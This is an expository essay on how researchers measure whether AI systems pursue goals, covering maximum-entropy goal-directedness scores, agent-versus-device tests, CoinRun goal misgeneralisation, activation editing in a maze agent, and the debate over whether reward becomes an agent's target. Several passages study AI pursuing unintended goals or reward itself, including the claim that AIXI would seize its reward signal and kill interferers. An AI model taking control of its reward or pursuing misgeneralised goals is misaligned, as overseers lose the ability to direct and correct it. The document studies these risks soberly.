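MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π_β(D | what the system observes) − ln(1/|D|) ) ].

Here π is the mouse's real policy, π_β is the predicted policy, and |D| is the number of options the mouse has. The first logarithm rises with the probability that π_β gave to the mouse's actual choice, and the second rises with the probability that a random guess would give it. The formula adds up the differences between the two over all the mouse's decisions and averages the total over its real behavior.

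Suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese with probability p. Its score is the maximum over q of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) + ln 2, which is reached at q = p. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69. One that does so three times in four scores 0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + ln 2, which is −0.56 + 0.69, or about 0.13. One that turns at random scores −0.69 + 0.69 = 0. For p = 0.8, MacDermott and colleagues get 0.19, which matches this expression.

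The score measures the strength of the evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese, so it falls from 0.69 to 0.13 even though the mouse still usually finds the cheese. Over ten runs, the cheese hypothesis predicts the perfect mouse's behaviour 1,024 times better than guessing does. For the mouse that succeeds three times in four, ten runs typically favour the hypothesis by a factor of less than four.

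A mouse that always turns away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they note that one could give worse-than-random results negative scores. But a high score doesn't show that a system would correct its mistakes. Suppose a room is too cold or too warm with equal probability, and a thermostat's next switch decides whether it becomes comfortable. A working thermostat gets the maximum score. With Kenton and colleagues' altered heater, which cools the room, the thermostat makes the wrong switch every time and still gets the maximum score, although it fails their test for agents.

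### Finding the mouse's level of skill

In a longer maze, the observer needs an algorithm to find β. She starts with a guess for β and works backwards from the last move. She gives each move a value that combines its immediate utility with the utility a mouse with that β could expect to gain afterwards, then converts these values into probabilities of the mouse choosing each move. She then compares the predicted mouse's average utility with the real mouse's. She raises β if the real mouse does better and lowers it if the real mouse does worse, until the two averages match.

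The mouse that succeeds three times in four has an average utility of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The predicted mouse averages 0 at β = 0. Adding the difference between these averages to β gives β = 0.5, where the predicted mouse averages 0.46. Adding the new difference gives β = 0.54 and an average of 0.49. β settles at about 0.55, where q is 0.75. For a perfect mouse, β rises without limit while the score approaches 0.69.

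The units of utility don't matter because the algorithm adjusts β. If the observer doubles every utility, the best β halves and the score stays the same. A cruder method that fixed β at 1 would make the same mouse look more goal-directed if the observer wrote 2 for the cheese and −2 for missing it.

### When nobody knows what the mouse wants

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, she can try a whole class of them and keep the highest score. When only getting the cheese can matter to the mouse, she effectively has three to try, in which the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it, or doesn't care. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust the network along with β. This search may miss the best function, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the highest score in the class.

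They tested the method in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, while wind sometimes blows it an extra square towards a cliff along the top row. With a single goal square, the best policy scored 37.8 when measured against the real reward. Widening the goal to two, three and four squares gave scores of 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Scores mostly fell because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying, though the score rose slightly between three and four squares. When the method searched over unknown utility functions instead, the score stayed between 32 and 35 for every goal width. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the wider reward it had been optimised for.

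In another experiment they made an agent choose random moves more and more often, and both scores fell towards zero. When only a tenth of its moves were random, it scored 2.4 for the real reward, while the search found a different utility function for which it scored 26.1. A likely reason is that MEG assumes serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, but this agent made mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A system that has the right goal but makes mistakes in an unusual pattern can therefore appear to have a different goal.

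The result also depends on which variables the observer records. For example, she could measure one score at the junction for getting the cheese and another for ending up in a particular arm of the maze.

| Mouse | Score for cheese | Score for an arm |
|---|---|---|
| Always turns towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Turns towards it three times in four | 0.13 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Turns at random | 0 | 0 |

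An observer who never noticed the cheese would conclude that the first mouse had no goal. If she allowed utility to depend on the mouse's own actions and everything it observed, every deterministic system would get the maximum score, as the twitching robot did with its 1-or-0 function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving a system's actions out of its utility function. For the same reason, they say, we would learn little from a language model's score for the text it produces.

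MEG also doesn't always separate means from ends. If a mouse's moves today can affect next week's cheese only through where it is tomorrow, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's position as for next week's cheese. This helps an observer who can't wait a week, but she can't conclude that the mouse wants to be in that position for its own sake. The score also covers only the situations the system actually meets. As long as every desk stands on blue carpet, the office coffee robot can score equally well for reaching desks and for reaching blue carpet.

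### Goals against simple rules

Random behaviour is an easy rival to beat. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, instead compare the hypothesis that a system has a goal with the hypothesis that it follows a rule from inputs to outputs. They call systems of the first kind agents and systems of the second kind devices. Each hypothesis covers many possible systems, so they average over all of them to get the probability that an agent, or a device, would behave as the observed system did. If they start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

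P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent and M_device are those two averages.

The test uses a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent in this test wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes the best move towards it. A device chooses its move from a table, much as the tray machine does. The table has 24 rows, one for each combination of the device's last move and the kind of square in front of it.

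When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 that it was an agent, but when it ran in circles for 25 steps, they were more than 100 million to 1 that it was a device. A poor route can still suggest a goal. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away, and the agent hypothesis was strongly favoured because few simple rules would have got it there at all. On another run, it set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another, and it looked like an agent only when the hypothesis allowed for changes of goal.

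Orseau and colleagues also had the triangle turn whenever it met a wall. The method classed it as a device, but one might say that it wanted to avoid walls, and that wasn't among the four goals they considered. When the triangle moved at random, neither hypothesis predicted it well, yet the method gave "device" a probability of 92%. Classing something as a device can therefore mean little more than that it has none of the listed goals.

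At the junction, "turn towards the smell" predicts the perfect mouse as well as "get the cheese" does, so this method wouldn't settle whether the mouse has a goal. Orseau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the thermostat, which is about equally simple to describe as following a rule or as having a goal. But they think the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is best described as wanting to win, even when it chooses moves without searching ahead. Its goal takes a few words to state, while its internal rule is a huge list of numbers. Like Fernandez's test, this method doesn't require the system to contain the goal.

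### A classifier that looks at activations

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy looks like the product of optimising for some goal, without trying to identify which one. They generate policies in three ways. The first picks actions at random. The second gives every possible step a random reward and finds a policy that collects nearly as much as possible. The third does the same but gives most steps no reward, so a good policy usually has to look further ahead.

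A policy's score is how likely one of these methods is to produce it, divided by how likely a less goal-directed one is. Xu and Rivera estimate this by training a classifier to guess which method a policy came from. If the two methods are equally common and the classifier gives the more goal-directed one a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed where it was. A policy that optimises for something tends to keep moving until it reaches a good place. By this standard, a mouse that crosses an empty maze to one distant square is a good candidate for having a goal, even if nobody knows what the goal is.

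They then applied the idea to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained copies of it further on mathematics problems, using either a dense loss, which scored the model on every token (a word or part of a word), or a sparse loss, which scored it on one or ten random tokens. A classifier learned to identify which loss each copy was trained with from its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The classifier still mostly worked on copies trained on a different set of problems.

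This shows that sparse and dense training leave different traces inside a network, but it is much weaker evidence that either copy has more of a goal. If the graded tokens are chosen at random, both losses reward the same predictions on average, and the sparse one gives less guidance per problem. The classifier may be detecting how much guidance each copy received.

### A maze without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make the most sweeping criticism of such measures in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They begin with a mouse in a maze that has no cheese. Every route is equally good because none leads to cheese, so they argue that wandering about can't be distinguished from looking for cheese. A behavioural definition would then count every system as goal-directed towards whatever it can't affect.

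MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's MEG score is always 0 for a utility function it can't affect. If U is −1 whichever way the mouse turns, a cheese-seeking mouse has no reason to favour either side, so assuming that it seeks cheese predicts its turn no better than a random guess. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The behaviours do score equally, but only because none of them provides any evidence of the goal.

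Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the same result may deal with a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They are less sure about a mouse in a maze where both turns lead into a black hole. The mouse's score again depends on which variables the observer chooses. If utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, the score is 0, but if utility depends on the route, the score may be higher.

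A more serious problem is that a starving mouse in an empty maze gets the same score as a mouse that dislikes cheese. MacDermott and colleagues concede that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean there is none. The obvious remedy is to put cheese in the maze. If the mouse still doesn't reach it, we have to find out whether it doesn't want the cheese or can't find the way.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate wanting from ability. They define goal-directedness as

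GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the system's abilities − random result).

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement is noisy. To find out how accurately it can measure, the researchers separately ask it only to estimate a block's height. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, and the model would reach 18 cm if it measured as accurately as it did in the separate test. If it actually builds a tower of 17 cm, it has gained 2 cm out of a possible 3 cm, so its score is 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of its ability. A stone's score would be undefined, because both the actual and possible gains would be zero.

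Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1. They often estimated a height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but took too few measurements when it was part of a larger one. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The score measures how hard a model works at the specified objective, so a model that ignored the blocks to pursue a goal of its own would score badly.

A newer test also starts from a stated goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes how Chiappetta and Mahari grade a system's purpose with a definition of intentionality drawn from American case law and philosophy. A purely reactive system is at level 0. A system that can restate its goal but is easily diverted from it is at level 1, and one that keeps to the goal within a single context is at level 2.

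### How much detail a goal has

Rajcic and Søgaard next object that a mouse that reliably finds its cheese could still have any of several goals. It may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want to eat it now or only secure it for later. Or it may just want to stop being hungry. We can always describe a more specific goal by adding a condition, such as winning a tennis match in under an hour instead of just winning it.

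Experiments can settle many of these questions. We can swap the piece of cheese, or feed the mouse beforehand. In CliffWorld, we could block the nearest goal squares and see whether the agent went to the others. But no set of experiments will cover every possible condition, and some questions may have no answer. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that wants cheese would be satisfied with legal rights to it. Presumably no fact about the mouse answers that. We can still show that it is after cheese rather than the left arm of the maze, just as we can measure a cloud's height without deciding exactly where its edge is.

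They then put two mice in the maze. Each responds to what the other does, so arrows in the causal model run both ways between their decisions. MEG requires a model without such loops. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, its best move depends on whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists can look for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither mouse would gain by changing its policy alone. But they have to make assumptions about how the mice reason about each other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

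This limits MEG, since AI systems increasingly deal with people and with each other. An experimenter could partly avoid the problem by recording how one mouse behaves and treating it as part of the maze for the other, but the score would then apply only when that same companion is present. But a quantity can be objective even if nobody can calculate it. Chess, for example, has a definite result under perfect play, though no computer has calculated it.

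### Looking for the goal inside

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system may not avoid these problems, because different systems can pursue cheese through different internal states. A probe, which is a small program trained to read information from a network's internal state, may therefore work on one system and fail on another. They add that a goal may lie partly outside the system, since a mouse may search for cheese while representing only something yellow. But an experimenter could offer this mouse a yellow toy. If it goes for the toy, "yellow" better describes what guides its search, while "cheese" describes what the search usually achieves.

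In their own experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks to sort points into two groups, each using one of two sets of points. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't directly encode goals. But a network's weights determine how it sorts any point, so if the two tasks required different sorting, the weights must contain that difference and the classifier failed to find it. Also, Xu and Rivera's classifier used activations instead of weights, and sorting points is at best a very minimal example of a goal.

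Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more informative evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in a maze written as text. Rotating or reflecting the maze did not significantly change its performance. When the maze contained a useless key, however, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

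They then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The best probe identified about three-quarters of the squares correctly and placed the model and the goal in roughly the right area. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but represented the maze imprecisely. Some of these moves must have fit the reconstructed maze by luck, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open maze.

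Being able to read a map from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a version of the maze in which the model or the goal stood elsewhere. Changing a single layer where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. They therefore don't claim to have found the state that directs the model to the goal. In a smaller maze-solving network, researchers have redirected the agent by editing its activations. The goal-based account needs this kind of causal evidence, which a behavioural score can't provide.

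### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a similar claim about agency in general. To call a system an agent, we first have to decide, among other things, where it ends and its environment begins. The paper describes these choices as arbitrary and calls them a reference frame, by analogy with physics.

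The analogy also suggests that a measurement can depend on a frame without being subjective. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and for each speed, everyone who measures it correctly gets the same number. Likewise, once an observer has specified the mouse's options, the target and the maze, the mouse's MEG score is not up to her. Dennett made a similar claim about the success of the intentional stance.

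The choice of frame isn't always arbitrary, because some frames let us predict more than others. If we describe the first mouse at the junction as wanting cheese, we can predict what it will do when the cheese moves, which we can't do if we describe its behavior only in terms of the arms of the maze. When two frames let us predict equally well under every change we can make, the choice between them may well be a matter of convenience, which is a reason to state the frame along with the score.

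Rajcic and Søgaard are right to make the more limited claim that no score shows whether a system has a goal unless someone specifies what might count as one. The measures also test different things, so a system can do well on one and badly on another. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

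For AI safety, they would rather simulate many agents together and watch how goal-directed behaviour arises, without attributing mental states to the agents. They would look for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms. But a mouse that runs back and forth all day persists at running, not at reaching any particular place, so an observer still has to decide what a simulated agent would be persisting at.

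## A game agent whose learned goal differs from its reward

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps from the left end of a level towards a coin at the right end. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents perform on levels they weren't trained on. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they need. Touching an enemy or an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward.

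Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on this game and then moved the coin, but the agent still ran to the end of the level. Its objective could be getting the coin, which the reward specified; going right, which the agent seems to have learned; or whatever utility function an observer fits to its runs.

### Moving the coin

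The agent was a neural network that took in screen pixels and produced a move. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to a numerical reward. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right end, next to a wall. After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent avoided enemies and obstacles as competently as before but generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

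The share of coins collected is a misleading measure, because an agent that always runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior.

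Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test, and moving it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere.

It is surprising that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough, because this changes the average reward so little. Suppose an agent that only runs right misses the coin in 45% of those levels. It would average 9.91 points, compared with 10 for an agent that seeks the coin. If only one level in 10,000 had a moved coin, the difference would be less than a thousandth of a point, and training that only roughly maximises average reward could easily leave the agent running right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training to minimise the worst-case regret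 instead, where regret is the gap between an agent's reward on a level and the best possible reward. The agent that runs right has a regret of 10 whenever it misses the coin, however rare such levels are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can remain when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy the theory requires.

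Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in three other games.

| What earned reward in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese, always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| A yellow diagonal line in a maze | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Usually chose the gem (89% of the time) |
| Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

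In the last game, keys were useful only for opening chests, and the agent needed only half of them. The game displayed pictures of the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach them.

### A direction, a wall or a habit

The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level rather than just going right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time.

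The training algorithm, PPO, uses an actor to choose moves and a critic to estimate how much reward will follow from the current position. The critic did rate the wall highly. It gave high values to positions near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the agent could pass through the wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before it did.

The critic resembles an internal standard of value in that it grades situations and its grades helped to shape the actor during training. But the finished agent takes its moves from the actor alone, so it can run straight past the position that the critic rates highest. The goal-based account requires a standard that still affects the agent's moves, so the critic doesn't qualify.

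The wall test also doesn't show whether the actor has a goal or only a habit of pressing right. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, but they tested the definition on paths they had constructed in a grid, not on the CoinRun agent. The maze agent that went to the corner is better evidence of a goal, because each maze was different and an agent that just pressed up and right would soon have run into a dead end.

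A policy that people can read may turn out to contain no goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that lead to a move. The agent consistently solved a small grid with lava and a goal square. The tree showed that the agent had learned to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition it looks more like a failure of capability, since the agent wasn't competently heading anywhere else.

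### What reward does to a network

A reward can shape an agent without becoming anything the agent represents. Suppose an agent has a single parameter, θ, and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, it is equally likely to go left or right. A coin on the right earns 10 points. After each attempt, a basic learning algorithm adds to θ

learning rate × reward × slope,

where the slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen move's probability rises with θ. For a move to the right, this is 1 minus the probability of going right. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first move to the right adds 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 to θ, and the probability of going right rises from 0.5 to 0.62. A second adds about 0.38 and raises the probability to 0.71. A move to the left earns nothing and changes nothing.

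When training stops, the agent contains only θ. The 10 points determined how much θ changed, but the agent has no record of them or of the coin. PPO is more complicated. It makes a move more likely when the result is better than the critic predicted, and it limits the size of each change. But the reward still acts only by changing parameters. If Langosco and colleagues had coded the game to award the 10 points for reaching the spot beside the wall instead of for touching the coin, every number in the training and the finished network would have been the same.

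In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner developed this point in an essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. In his example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot might later work out what the button does, but this alone gives it no reason to press it, because training has strengthened an interest in rubbish rather than in button presses.

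Turner argues that training selects for anything that always comes with reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If the agent gets reward only at a goal square, and that square is the only red thing in the maze, training also selects for reaching red things. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few of them make this their main aim. Theorems that guarantee an agent will learn the best policy for a reward assume that it explores widely enough to find every source of reward, which no agent in the real world could safely do.

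In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that even during training, the reward sometimes doesn't match the task. An agent that picks whatever it expects to be rewarded then does better than one that tries to complete the task, so he expects training to favour the reward-seeking agent once agents understand enough about the world. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replies that an agent that already wants to complete the task may avoid situations that would teach it to want reward instead. Christiano thinks this could work only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden adds that when people give the reward, an agent can almost always get slightly more of it by working out what they will rate highly.

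CoinRun can't settle this dispute, because touching the coin and getting the reward always happened together. Turner is right that reward need not become the agent's goal, as the agent with one parameter shows. His further claim, that reward usually won't become the main goal, is a prediction about particular kinds of training. In a later post on his website, turntrout, he explains that he has become less confident of it for language models, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser unless someone sets out to make one.

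### A search inside the network

A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches possible parameters for those that score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls a trained network a mesa-optimiser if the network itself runs a search, for example through possible plans, and grades the options by an internal objective, called its mesa-objective.

A mesa-optimiser in CoinRun might imagine several routes, estimate how far to the right each would take it, and follow the best. It would then have an internal standard of value that differed from its reward. But a network that had only learned when to run and when to jump might play the game exactly the same way. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't show mesa-optimisation, and that goal misgeneralisation can happen without it.

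### An agent built to seek reward

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, really does aim at reward. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes how it works in cycles. AIXI acts, and its environment returns an observation and a number, which is the reward. In cycle k, it chooses the action that begins the plan with the highest expected value of

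r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_m,

where m is the last cycle. To calculate this, it considers every computer program that could be producing what it has seen so far. A program that is n bits long gets a weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs count for more. No real computer could carry out the whole calculation. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI is optimal only on average over all these environments, and other agents may do better in a particular one.

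AIXI begins without knowing what earns reward, so it might also run past a moved coin. Suppose two programs fit the CoinRun levels it has played. A 100-bit program gives 10 points for reaching the end, and a 102-bit program gives 10 points for touching the coin. AIXI halves a program's weight for each extra bit, so it gives the two programs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the coin is then moved and AIXI has time to reach only one of the two places, it expects 8 points from the end and 2 from the coin, so it runs to the end. It earns nothing there, which rules out the first program, and in the next level it goes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agent would keep running right, because nothing changes its parameters after training. AIXI was mistaken about how to earn reward, but there is no evidence that the trained agent was trying to get the coin at all.

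*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target states an agent acts to reach from the metric that measures its success. The CoinRun agent's metric was reaching the coin, but its target, if it had one, was the right end of the level. For AIXI, the metric is also the target, because AIXI grades its plans by expected reward. AIXI therefore has an internal standard of value, but the environment determines what meets it. A separate question, which also arises for people, is whether a goal that others supply can be an agent's own.

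An agent that aims at the reward signal itself has a reason to take control of it. Turner agrees that AIXI would do so, and would kill anyone who might interfere. He doesn't think we can learn much about trained systems from this, because he knows of no reason to expect their training to lead towards AIXI.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

To find out whether a learned objective inside an agent guides its behaviour, researchers have to change the agent's internals. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with another of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner.

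Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. Always guessing "cheese" predicted 71.4% of its choices, and a formula based on three distances predicted 82.4%. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even allowing for the length of the path to it, so seeing cheese nearby apparently drew the agent towards it.

The researchers then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers, and in 11 of them high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' numbers with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

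Mini and colleagues also raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 in the layer. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that the raised number corresponded to. This control was only partial, and was weaker for places far from the route to the top right corner. In mazes without cheese, they measured the probability of each move along the direct path to a chosen square. The typical probability was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. At those rates, the agent has about a 1% or 3% chance, respectively, of following a ten-move path exactly, though it might still arrive by a less direct route. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must also track cheese in ways they hadn't found.

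These edits show that a state inside the network tracks the cheese and helps determine where the agent goes. It is less clear that the state is an internal standard of value, because it marks where the cheese is and doesn't grade cheese as better than anything else. A hungry man who is told that the bakery has moved will walk to the new address, but he wants bread as much as before. In the same way, raising the number may have given the agent a false belief about where to find cheese without changing what it wants.

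Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's numbers with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the agent was choosing its moves. The agent became much less likely to head for the cheese, but this was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from it. Adding an extra copy of the difference did not make it more likely to head there. Whatever makes the agent move towards the marked square must lie at least partly elsewhere in the network, and these edits did not remove it.

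### Values one could change

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt (2022), distinguishes two reasons for asking what an agent values. We may want a short description of what it does, perhaps so that we can help it. Or we may want to know what to change so that it pushes the world in a direction we choose instead. A description of what the agent does may not tell us what to change.

His clearest example of an agent we could redirect has a utility function in a separate box and searches for the action that leads to the highest-scoring world. We can make it produce a different kind of world by replacing the function. People have no such box, since many parts of the brain influence behaviour without amounting to what we call our values. He adds that even the agent with the box must understand which worlds are possible before it can score them, and its values may change as it gains that understanding.

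"Goes right" is a good description of the CoinRun agent, but an engineer couldn't use it to work out which parameters to change to make the agent go left. She could direct the maze agent to a new location by raising one number in its network, with moderate success, but she couldn't use the same method to make it avoid cheese or look for the longest corridor. AIXI is easy to redirect as long as someone else controls its reward.

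Another way to specify an agent's values is to choose its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training determines which objects agents pursue later. They trained 108 agents in small mazes that each contained one coloured shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned to reach a single object, and the rest learned to reach one object and, later in training, a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including some with colours and shapes it had not seen before, and recorded which object it reached first.

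The agents largely ranked the objects, though nothing in their training had required them to. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B was 1/(1 + e^(score B − score A)). When they fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents trained on one object and then another often still preferred features of the first.

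In their model of how this happens, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the rewarded object's value to a fixed level. In a simplified version, that level is 4 and all features start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red diamond is now worth 2, so training on it next adds 1 to red and 1 to diamond. The red diamond reaches 4, but the red cross has risen to 3 + 2 = 5. The agent would choose the red cross about 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the red diamond. If the second object had been a black diamond, black and diamond would have gained 2 each, and the two objects would have tied.

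The full model allows for agents learning to value some features faster than others and confusing features with one another. Fitted only to agents that had learned one object, it predicted the preferences of agents that had learned two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the order explained relatively little of the variation. All the agents had the same kind of network and learned in the same kind of maze, so the results may not carry over to other systems.

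These preferences are better evidence than a utility function invented after the fact, because they predict choices the researchers had set aside for testing. But Brown and Young derived the scores and feature values from the agents' training and behaviour, and didn't look for them in each network's 4.8 million parameters. An engineer could use the model to choose training that produces the preferences she wants without knowing whether anything inside the agent ranks the objects.

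### Goals that come from learning

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that the way a system learns can give it goals. He begins with Dretske's view that an agent must have learned to act on an internal state because of what that state indicates. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, meets this condition but doesn't seem to pursue anything. In training, it learns to answer "panda" when it is in a state that goes with pictures of pandas.

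According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour, meaning it doesn't produce an output because of what that output makes possible later. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, and its training corrects each answer separately. A reinforcement learner's actions, however, affect the situations it meets, and it learns from rewards that arrive several steps later.

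He explains this with Q-learning, a method that estimates the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s, written Q(s, a). After each action, it moves the estimate some way towards a better one, in proportion to

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose an agent can take an apple worth 2 points, which ends the game, or climb a ladder to a platform where it can take a coin worth 10. Let γ be 0.9, let all estimates start at 0, and let each update close half the gap. The first time the agent takes the coin, the estimate for doing so rises to 5. The next time it climbs the ladder, it earns no immediate reward, but the estimate for climbing rises by half of 0.9 × 5, to 2.25. The estimate for taking the apple can never exceed 2, so the agent starts to prefer the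 ladder because it leads to the coin.

The CoinRun agent also meets Butlin's condition, since it learned to make jumps that earned no reward themselves but got it closer to the coin. On his view it is an agent in a minimal sense, even after its training has ended. Kenton and colleagues would generally deny this, because they ask whether the finished policy would still adapt, whereas Butlin counts the learning that produced it. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin reserves a richer form of agency, which he says may reasonably be called acting for reasons, for systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead. AIXI would qualify, but PPO doesn't require an agent to have such a model.

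The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that systems become more agentive as they acquire better ways of keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose. The maze network does poorly on this measure because it can head for either the cheese or the corner, depending partly on how close the cheese looks.

Butlin's account makes it harder to say what the CoinRun agent's goal is. He holds that a history of learning can set the standard by which an agent succeeds or fails. If the standard comes from what earned reward, the agent fails when it runs past the coin. If it comes from the behaviour that training strengthened, the agent succeeds when it runs to the end. The agent's training history fits both readings, because the coin was at the end of every level.

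## Wanting without valuing in the unwilling addict

Showing that the CoinRun agent wants to go right wouldn't show that it values going right, because people often want things they don't value. For example, a man addicted to a drug may hate his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refuse it, and he takes it every time. An economist with a record of his choices would say that he prefers taking the drug, but the man himself would say that the drug is worthless and that he wishes he didn't want it.

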